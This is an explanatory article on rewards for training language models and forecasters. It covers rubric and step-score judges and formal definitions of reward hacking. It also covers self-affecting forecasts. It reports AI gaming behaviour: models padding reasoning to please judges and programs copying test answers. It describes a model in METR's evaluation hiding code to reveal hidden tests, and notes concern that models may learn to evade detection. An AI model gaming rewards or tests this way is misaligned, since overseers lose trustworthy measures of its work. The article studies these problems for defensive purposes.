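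Neither result settles whether step scores make a good reward. Lightman and colleagues never used the scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions, so that model had no chance to learn which steps the scorer rated highly. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) treats it as an open question whether step supervision learned in mathematics carries over to medicine or law, where errors are less clear-cut.

### Rubrics and rankings in training

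Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on scores for its reasoning. They mainly wanted to reduce unexplained jumps to a right answer, which they call miracle steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, and a small model learned to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. They trained another small model on about 9,000 maths problems, once with an outcome reward and once with the rubric score. The table counts faults in solutions that reached the right answer.

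| Fault | After outcome reward | After rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained jump to the right answer | 175 | 50 |
| Operation used without checking that it is allowed | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The unexplained jumps probably come from recalled answers. When Mang and colleagues asked the model for answers without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely for 83% of problems with these jumps, compared with 63% of problems with other faults.

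Harmless errors became more common, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the problem requires only the size of x. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer derivations, which leave more room for mistakes. They deny that the model was padding its solutions to raise its score, because longer solutions were less likely to pass a check of both answer and reasoning. This doesn't rule out padding, because the scorer may have favored longer solutions even though they passed the check less often.

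On the 2024 AIME competition, the share of problems with at least one sound, correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scorer's training examples and judged the final solutions. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's judgments with people's and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model, but they couldn't separate the benefit of the rubrics from that of Gemini's ability. Flawed positives still made up 17.6% of the solutions that the scorer gave 10 out of 10.

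Jia and colleagues compared several rewards on questions about images. All of them gave 1 for a correct answer, and three added a score for the reasoning. One took this score from a step scorer, another from a judge that read solutions one at a time, and the third from a judge that read all the correct solutions to a question together and ranked them, with ties allowed.

Suppose four of eight solutions are correct, and the judge ranks A first, B and C tied for second, and D last. Each correct solution gets one point for every other correct solution it beats and half a point for every tie. Dividing these totals by three gives scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the average of 0.5 and adding one point for a correct answer gives total rewards of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong answers get 0, so even the worst-argued correct solution earns more than a wrong one.

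| Training | Correct answers | Correct and consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Outcome reward | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Outcome plus step scorer | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Outcome plus one-at-a-time judge | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Outcome plus ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

The outcome reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points but did not raise the share of answers that matched their own reasoning. With ranking, that share was 7.3 points higher than with the outcome reward. Ranking also gave steadier rewards than the one-at-a-time judge. When Jia and colleagues repeated the judging on the same solutions, the variance of the rewards was 0.016 with ranking and 0.026 with the one-at-a-time judge.

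"Consistent" is a weaker standard than "sound", though. It requires only that the reasoning lead to the stated answer. A solution that derives −11 and then answers 10 fails, but a bad argument that leads to the stated answer would pass. The test's 2,500 questions are enough to make the lead over the outcome reward convincing, but the 2.4-point lead over the one-at-a-time judge is less certain.

### Reasoning that only looks good

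The main objection to process rewards is that a judge of reasoning is another proxy. A model can raise its score by writing reasoning that the judge rates highly, whether or not it is sound. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The noise averages out over many solutions, as the luck in Ann's bets did, but the bias remains, so a model that learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates will keep being rewarded for it.

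In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition problems with step scores as its only reward. With one scorer, which estimated the chance of success, the reward was the score for the last step. It rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the model never got more than 4% of the answers right. To find out what had raised the scores, they reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model, so 43% of the gain had come from style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but that doesn't show that the reasoning had improved, since so few answers were right.

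The other scorer checked each step of a solution for errors, and the reward was the lowest score any step received. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no mathematical errors because it made no mathematical claims.

This was a harsh test, because the problems were too hard for the model and the reward didn't depend on the answer. But the same weakness can appear in milder forms. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites studies in which models added many correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote very few, without getting more answers right. Averaging the step scores rewards padding. If the ticket solution gained ten trivial steps scored 1.0 each, its average would rise from 0.53 to 0.89,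 while its lowest score would stay at 0.2.

Rubrics have similar problems. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer open-ended medical and science questions, with a judge checking each answer against a rubric. Every 25 training steps, they measured how often a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected the rubric points that the training judge had newly begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rejection rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

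Before training, there was little sign of a problem with the weak judge. Only about 10% of its verdicts on the untrained model's medical answers credited a point that most of the panel rejected. Training favours responses that cause such errors, because they earn the same reward as responses that deserve the point. The judge often credited responses that met only part of a requirement, such as naming a drug when the rubric also required the dose. It also credited claims that were only implied, and statements that were on the right topic but missed the exact point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake, about a seventh as often.

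A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred it to the original model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

This doesn't happen every time. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that gains from a rubric reward held up when two judges from different model families graded the answers without the rubric. Developers can watch for gaming during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge regrades the same responses every 20 training steps. If the training judge scores too high by a constant amount, the gap between the two scores stays the same, so a widening gap is a sign of gaming.

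Training against a model's visible reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative about how the model reached its answer.

### Keeping the answer in charge

Many developers now use process scores to adjust an outcome reward instead of replacing it. *VeriGate* (2026) calls it problematic to use step scorers as the main reward, because they are trained on imperfect labels and have quirks a model can exploit.

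In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) use step scores to rank wrong answers without giving them a bonus overall. In one case, a model asked to maximise an expression in four variables assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, when the true maximum is about 0.81. Its tidy working got a process score of 0.736. Wrong answers to that problem averaged 0.643, so the method credits this one with only the difference, 0.093. Correct answers keep their full process score on top of the outcome reward.

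A small model trained with this reward scored 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% for one trained with an outcome reward and twice as many attempts per problem. This supports using step scores, but the evidence for the subtraction is weaker, since a version without it did equally well on AIME 2024. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues measured only final answers, so we can't tell whether the reasoning improved.

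Another remedy is to calibrate the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor (*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 2026) asked a judge for the probability that an answer was correct, without showing it the answer key. They asked with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because judges tend to favour one position. Then they adjusted the probabilities using 1,024 labelled responses. The judge's calibration error during training was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same model and read in the usual way.

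A small model trained on these probabilities improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH-500, nearly matching the 76.9% it reached when trained with the answer key. Random rewards added less than a point. On problems that the model mostly failed, the judge was overconfident again, giving answers an average probability of 28% when 17% were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge, so an independent test would help. They saw no gaming, but their runs lasted only 100 steps. One of the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues improved on an outside benchmark until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain.

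Calibration also doesn't deal with lucky answers, because the judge mainly assesses whether the answer is right. Agnihotri and Kapoor do have a version that gives partial credit for the expected share of steps before the first error. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that $42 is correct, and puts the first error at step 2 with a probability of 80%, at step 3 with 10%, and nowhere with 10%. The expected share is 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.1 = 0.43. Their formula gives half of this credit, weighted by the 10% chance that the answer is wrong, so the total reward is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.92, and the false sum barely lowers it. The step credit is meant to distinguish wrong answers whose first error comes late from those whose first error comes early.

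The safest option is to avoid a learned judge. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) used generated arithmetic problems with known intermediate steps, so a program could check each step of a solution against the correct one. Adding these checks to the reward reduced reward hacking and made the reasoning more accurate. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same idea to solutions built from operations with declared input and output types, which a program can check at every step. Fluent writing can't influence such a check, but a program can't verify most reasoning about medicine, law or world events.

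### Holding people to account for how they decide

Employers face a similar choice between *process accountability*, where people must justify how they reached a judgement, and *outcome accountability*, where they answer for how it turned out. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, had people decide whether to put more money into a losing course of action. Those who expected others to evaluate how they decided were less inclined to keep investing than those who expected to answer for the results. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed studies of this kind and also favoured process accountability. People thought more self-critically when they had to explain their reasoning to an audience whose views they didn't know.

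In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a tournament to be held accountable for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. Over ten months, forecasters accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and their lead grew. But process accountability led people to share knowledge that made others more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

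The number of outcomes may explain the conflict. Someone deciding whether to rescue a failing investment gets a single result, and fear of it can push her to keep spending. Tournament forecasters see many questions resolve, so luck affects their scores less and they learn more from those scores.

Written rationales carry some information about accuracy. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) found in *What Do Forecasting Rationales Reveal About Thinking Patterns of Top Geopolitical Forecasters?* that the best forecasters weighed conflicting views more often, made more comparisons with similar cases and wrote more about the past. These correlations may weaken if an organiser starts paying for such features, because a forecaster who has already settled on 70% can add a comparison with past cases to her rationale without changing the number.

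## How does an accidental success become a learned exploit?

A forecaster who pads her rationale to please a judge does it deliberately. A language model can pick up a similar habit without any plan, because the training algorithm makes whatever scored well more common.

Suppose a model has to write a short program, which earns 1 point if it passes three tests and 0 if it doesn't. When the model tries to solve the problem, its program passes 30% of the time. The tests are in a file that the program can open. Because the model samples its responses at random, in about one attempt in 1,000 it writes a program that opens the file and prints the expected answers. That program earns 1 point, the same as one that solves the problem.

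If a group of eight attempts contains two honest passes, one copied pass and five failures, the average reward is 0.375, and all three passes score 0.625 above it. If every honest attempt fails on a harder problem, the copied pass scores 0.875 above the average and is the only attempt that training reinforces. Either way, copying becomes slightly more common, so it turns up in more groups and training reinforces it more often. Training also refines the trick. If one version works only when the file is in the usual folder and another searches for it, the second passes more often and gradually replaces the first.

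Luck tends to average out over many attempts, but exploiting a loophole earns a reward every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites two experiments that show the difference. Plesner and colleagues found that random marking errors of up to 15% did little damage to training. Egashira and colleagues found that when the errors kept favouring the same wrong answers, training stalled or collapsed.

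*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example from a racing game, in which a boat spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track.

### How fast an exploit can spread

An idealised model shows how something so rare can take over. The odds of the exploit are its probability divided by the probability of honest work. Suppose each update multiplies them by a fixed amount that depends on how much more the exploit pays:

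odds after t updates = starting odds × e^(η × (exploit's reward − honest reward) × t),

where η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and rewards of 1 and 0.3, each update multiplies the odds by e^0.07, or about 1.07. The odds start at 1 to 999 and have to reach 1 to 1, which takes ln(999)/0.07 ≈ 99 updates.

The exploit reaches 1% of attempts after 33 updates, 10% after 67, half after 99 and 90% after 130. Over the first 33 updates, a developer would have little chance of noticing it. At update 33, the average reward has risen only from 0.300 to 0.307, and someone who read 50 attempts would have a 60% chance of finding no exploit at all. Later, the reward climbs towards 1 while the share of problems the model really solves falls towards zero. Skalse and colleagues describe a similar pattern in studies from 2018 and 2022, where the measured and true rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly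 collapsed.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that every update reflects the average reward of each strategy, but each update is actually computed from a sample of attempts. If the exploit occurs in one attempt in 1,000, a group of eight attempts will include it less than 1% of the time, and training can't reinforce an exploit that never appears.

The estimate of 99 updates also ignores how ordinary training methods treat rare responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, scales a response's effect on its own probability by that probability. In the simplest version, with two strategies, if p is the exploit's share of attempts, its log-odds rise by 0.1 × 2 × 0.7 × p(1 − p) per update. At p = 0.001, the rise is 0.00014 instead of 0.07, so the exploit takes about 7,200 updates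 instead of 99 to reach half of attempts. If it started at one attempt in 100, it would take about 770.

Honest work may also improve. If it passed 90% of the time, the gap in reward would be only 0.1, and even the fast version of the model would need about 690 updates. But a real model that learns a trick on one problem may start using it on similar ones, which would speed up the learning. The figure of 99 is therefore not a forecast for any real system.

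### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of a reward that could lead training astray. They compare the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with the *proxy*, the reward that the training uses. Let J(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

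Moving from π to π′ would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. In the programming example, honest work averages 0.3 on both rewards, while copying earns 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, so the tests are hackable. Chance alone doesn't make a reward hackable, because J is an average. If Ann is paid her plain profit, declining the bad bet still earns more on average than accepting it, however often she gets lucky.

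The paper's main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of which its owner values equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms.

That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. It averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. Another policy cleans only the attic and earns 1 on both. The second policy scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner prefers the first.

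Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. When an agent can use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If those frequencies are coordinates, each policy is a point, and any reward that varies between policies rises steadily in one direction. Unless both rewards rise in the same direction, some small change in policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such changes exist even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

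With a finite list of policies, that step may not land on any of them, so a useful unhackable proxy can exist. The 2022 paper claimed that one always exists if at least two policies on the list behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding that the points must not all lie on one line. Two points always do, and a proxy can only rank two policies correctly, reverse them or tie them, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, hackable or useless, respectively.

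A language model samples its responses at random, so nearly any imperfect reward for it is hackable in this sense. The definition is therefore little help in predicting which rewards will cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict because it includes pairs of policies that training would never reach, and they stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. They recommend limiting how much training optimizes the proxy and checking the trained model before using it. In the fast version of the growth model, stopping training after 33 updates would leave the exploit at 1%.

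A definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, quoted in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is less strict. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. The tests in the programming example are still hackable under this definition. Before training, nearly every program that passes them solves the problem, but the policy with the highest score copies every time and solves nothing.

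### Training on tests that miss mistakes

Many loopholes are less obvious than a readable answer file. A test suite, for example, may have too few tests to catch every wrong program. Zhang measured what happens when a model trains on such tests in a July 2026 study whose main analyses were preregistered.

Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection, using GRPO for 400 steps. One version based the reward on the original tests, about three per exercise, while the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran each version five times.

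With the original tests, 8.82% of all attempts were *false positives*, programs that earned the reward but failed the longer set of tests. They made up about 15% of rewarded attempts. (One passage in the paper gives 8.82% as a share of rewarded attempts, but the paper's other figures fit only a share of all attempts.) Zhang classified all 2,821 of these programs and verified 47.57% as wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. About 7% of rewards therefore went to code with real bugs.

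Many of the other false positives came from faults in the longer tests. In one exercise, which was to find the longest run of capital letters, a bug in the reference solution made 48 of the 102 extra tests require wrong answers. The verified share started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang's rules excluded more cases like this. It was 45.37% in a second model and 62.78% in a third, though the third model's audit was the least thorough.

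False positives did not become noticeably more common during training. They made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. On exercises that neither version had trained on, the longer tests gave an advantage of only 0.20 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

Zhang also sampled programs from three models before any training. For 9 of 11 recurring errors (7 or 10 under other ways of counting), the untrained models' false positives gave the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected mistakes the models already made and didn't introduce new ones. The same mistake passes the same tests every time, so this kind of selection differs from picking a lucky winner out of many applicants.

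The growth model may explain why these mistakes didn't spread. Copying the answers spreads because it passes more often than honest work. A program with an undetected bug earns the same reward as a correct one, so when both appear in a group, training reinforces them equally. However, in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every pass was a false positive, so training reinforced only incorrect programs. Zhang still detected no growth in false positives.

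A preregistered follow-up trained the second and third models for 800 steps and again found no growth, though it had a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise in the third model. All the models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the exercises were short, so results could differ for larger models and longer tasks.

### When models do learn the exploit

Other studies have found exploits that grow with training. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, saw a model get better at earning undeserved credit from a weak judge. Zhang also cites several 2026 coding experiments on more deliberate tricks. Taufeeque and colleagues studied programs that contained the expected answers to known tests. Beigi and colleagues planted loopholes, such as letting a program return an object that counts as equal to any answer.

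These tricks spread because they work on many problems and can succeed where honest work fails, so they earn more reward. An undetected bug usually helps on only one exercise. That probably explains much of the difference from Zhang's result, though the studies also used different models and tasks. Zhao and colleagues report that reward hacking gets worse as coding tasks get longer, which suggests that Zhang's short exercises were a mild test.

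Learning an exploit may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, on the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use for models they release. Zhang cites it for the finding that a model that learns to hack its reward can become broadly *misaligned*, meaning it behaves against its developers' intentions in other ways too. According to Zhang, the effect depends on the exploit meaning cheating, which an honest mistake doesn't. Zhang's experiment didn't test whether undetected bugs could have a similar effect.

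### When exploits distort a measurement

Exploits also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

METR (2026) reported in June that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how it scores these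 attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

A simpler example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model solves two of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the tester discards the five tasks where it cheated. Its success rate without cheating could differ from all three, because it might have solved some of those five honestly.

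METR normally counts cheating as failure. By that measure, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. After discarding the cheating attempts, it had no data on several of the most informative long tasks. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

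The rate of cheating may also depend on the prompts and task wording, not only on the model. METR adds that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could be a bad sign, because training may have taught them to avoid detection.

### Which reward errors do harm

Some reward errors make little difference to training. Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect, which depends on the reward a response gets, the model's current average reward and how likely the model is to produce that response.

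A scoring error is usually harmless if the response still gets less than the average reward. If the average is 0, training discourages a bad response whether it scores −0.5 or −1. An error also has little effect if the model almost never gives the response, but this protection weakens as training continues. The theorem behind it requires the response to start out exponentially rarer as the length of training increases. An exploit that starts at one attempt in 1,000 can look harmless for a long time and still take over after 7,200 updates.

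The best-known harmful error is giving a bad response a higher reward than the best one. Giving a bad response a moderate reward can also do harm if the model initially produces it much more often than the best response, because training may get stuck on it.

For the same reason, giving a mediocre response less reward than it deserves can help. Suppose the best response gets a reward of 1, a mediocre one gets 0.8 and all others get −1. The model gives the best response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and the others 49%, so its average reward is −0.08. In the simplest version of the theory, the push on each response is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. This is 0.01 × 1.08 = 0.011 for the best response and 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for the mediocre one. The push on the mediocre response is about 40 times as strong, so it soon displaces the best one. If the mediocre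 response got −1 instead, the average would be −0.98, and only the best response would have a positive push.

Shang and colleagues tested this idea by training a small model to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with the half-point reward, but it could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

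This is consistent with Clay and colleagues' success with partial credit, because an all-or-nothing reward works only if the model sometimes gets everything right. Shang and colleagues themselves found cases where half points worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

The theory is still a weak guide to choosing a reward. Shang and colleagues trained language models with 13 reward models and tried to predict which would help most. Ignoring mistakes that are harmless according to the theory usually improved the predictions, but their correlation with the actual gains stayed below 0.4.

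### How much repairs help

A developer can repair a reward by adding tests, as Zhang did, or by checking answers before the reward reinforces them. Checking can help when there is no answer key, because some developers in that situation reward whichever answer the model gives most often, which can turn a common mistake into a learned one. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 responses share a wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 give other wrong answers. If the most common answer is rewarded, the 18 wrong responses score 0.44 above the average reward and the 10 right ones score 0.56 below it.

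Shen and colleagues trained a second model to check the most common answer, using problems with known answers as training data. If the model rejects that answer, it checks the second most common. If it rejects both, no response earns a reward. They applied both methods to the same 92,160 responses to maths problems. The checker reduced false positives by 73.1% and total errors from 5,100 to 3,365, but it withheld the reward from a larger number of correct responses.

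The table compares the two repairs with the method from Ding and colleagues that gives flawed positives less reward than sound solutions.

| Repair | Effect on reward errors | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|
| More tests per exercise (Zhang) | Removed 8.4 points of inflated training reward | +0.2 points on new exercises, within the margin of error |
| Checking the most common answer (Shen and colleagues) | 73% fewer false positives, but more correct responses unrewarded | Less than +1 point on MATH500 |
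| Less reward for flawed positives (Ding and colleagues) | Flawed share of correct answers on AIME 2025 fell from 10.9% to 1.7% | +4 points on AIME 2025 |

The models and tasks differ, so the table can't show which repair is best, but it does show that removing most of the errors may improve ability only slightly. On MATH500, Shen and colleagues' method closed about two-thirds of the gap to training with true answers, though there was little room for improvement. On AMC23, a harder test for the model they used, a checker raised accuracy from 56.1% to 59.4% and closed 38.5% of the gap.

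Zhang's repair mainly made the training score more trustworthy, and developers could do much of it with little effort. Sampling 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model was enough to predict where false positives would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Fixing the tests for 18 of the 250 exercises would remove about half of the false positives, though some of those exercises need fixes to their longer tests.

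Finding loopholes before training is safer than correcting the reward afterwards, because a model can retain an exploit even when it rarely uses it. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, as Zhang describes it, the rate of hacking fell to 3% under a correct reward, but the model kept the ability it had learned.

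## Can a forecaster improve its score by changing the event?

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Many published forecasts do affect it. Drivers who read that a road will be jammed take another route, and depositors who read that a bank may fail withdraw their money. A forecast is *self-affecting* if publishing it changes the probability of the event. Machine learning researchers call this *performative prediction*, a term that *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) traces to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

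People may want something other than accuracy from such a forecast. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* describes a projection from summer 2014 that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015. The projection assumed no further intervention and turned out far too high, but it helped trigger the international response that prevented the worst outcome. Sempere and Lawsen note more generally that the forecast that minimises deaths might not be the most accurate one.

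### When the honest forecast scores worse

Suppose Ann publishes the probability that a charity will reach its fundraising target. Donors like to back a success, so if she reports r, the true probability becomes

q = 0.3 + 0.5r.

A report is *self-consistent* (a "fixed point" in the papers) if it is still right after people have read it. Here that means r = 0.3 + 0.5r, so r = 0.6. Ann's expected Brier loss is q(1 − q) + (r − q)², where the first term comes from chance and the second from the error in her report.

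| Ann's report | Resulting probability | Loss from chance | Loss from inaccuracy | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The total loss is 0.3 − 0.1r, so Ann does best by reporting 100%. That report is 20 points too high, but it makes success more likely and therefore easier to predict. Even a small increase from the honest report of 60% improves her score. If she moves to 61%, the loss from chance falls by about 0.001, while the loss from inaccuracy rises by only 0.000025.

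A forecaster can also do harm without misreporting her beliefs. Suppose depositors stay calm if a newspaper puts the chance of a bank run below 50%, and panic otherwise. The chance of a run is 20% if they stay calm and 95% if they panic, so a forecast of either 20% or 95% would be accurate once published. The expected Brier loss is 0.16 for the first and 0.0475 for the second. A forecaster who cares only about her score will therefore announce 95%, even though doing so raises the chance of a run from 20% to 95%.

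The same problem can occur in elections. A paper on polling quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* shows that a pollster can always find at least one forecast that will come true when published without changing the winner. There may also be forecasts that come true only because publishing them changed the winner.

Sometimes no honest forecast exists. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a surge in Covid-19 cases is above 50%. If distancing always prevents a surge and a surge always happens without it, every forecast above 50% makes a surge impossible and every other forecast makes it certain. When an event's probability changes with the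 forecast smoothly, without jumps, at least one forecast always matches the probability it produces.

### How far the best report strays from the truth

Switching to another proper rule wouldn't solve Ann's problem in general. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper rule and every self-consistent probability between 0% and 100%, the forecast could influence the event in some way that makes another report score better. This is true even if only one forecast is self-consistent and the event's probability always moves by less than the report does.

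These cases are typical. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if a smooth curve drawn at random determines how the report affects the event's probability, then under fairly mild conditions the best report has zero probability of being self-consistent, leaving aside reports of complete certainty. Under the Brier loss, the best report can still be honest when the self-consistent probability is exactly 50%, because a small change in probability there hardly affects how predictable the event is.

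The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast influences the event. The *slope* is the change in the event's probability per unit change in the report, which is 0.5 for the charity. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier loss, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is at most the slope times the report's distance from 50%. For Ann's report of 100%, the limit is 0.5 × 50 = 25 points, and the actual gap is 20. If the slope were only 0.2 and the self-consistent forecast were still 60%, her best report would be 63.3% and the resulting probability 60.7%. Misreporting would then reduce her expected loss by less than 0.001, so forecasters have little reason to misreport when their influence on the event is small.

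Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated influences. On average, the distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. Real forecasts may influence outcomes much less than the simulated ones did, so we can't infer from the simulation how large the errors would be in practice.

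For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows the maximum slope can make the error as small as she likes. The rule in the proof has stakes that grow exponentially with the reported probability, so the penalty for inaccuracy outweighs the gain from influence. But to keep Ann within 1 point of the truth at a slope of 0.5, the penalty for a small misreport near 67% would have to be about 4,200 times the penalty for the same misreport near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. They consider it unrealistic to pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%.

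The exponential rule doesn't make the forecaster neutral either. If several forecasts are self-consistent, she prefers the highest or the lowest, depending on which way the stakes grow. The designer could choose the version that favours 20% for the bank, but only if she already knows she wants to avoid a run. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence of a given strength.

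### Would a system trained for accuracy steer events?

Ann knows how donors will react to her forecast. A machine-learning system may have no such knowledge and no wish to influence anyone, so it is less obvious that it would exploit its influence. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a forecasting system whose makers want only accuracy. Characters worry that people will buy stocks because the system predicts they will rise, and that many will vote based on its predictions. They also worry that it will push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, however unpleasant.

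Whether training produces such behaviour depends on what the training algorithm compares. Suppose a model replaces Ann and starts by reporting 50%, which makes the charity's chance of success 55%. If the developer retrains the model to match the results, it learns to report 55%, which raises the chance to 57.5%. With repeated retraining, the report settles at 60%, where it matches the chance. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind reach self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions, because each update improves the report while treating the probability as fixed.

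Reinforcement learning can produce a different result. Suppose the model tries various reports, the developer publishes each one, and the algorithm reinforces those that earn the best Brier rewards. Higher reports have lower average losses, so training pushes the model towards 100%, even if the model doesn't know that donors exist. The outcomes and the scoring rule are the same as before, but the algorithm now also reinforces the report's effect on the event.

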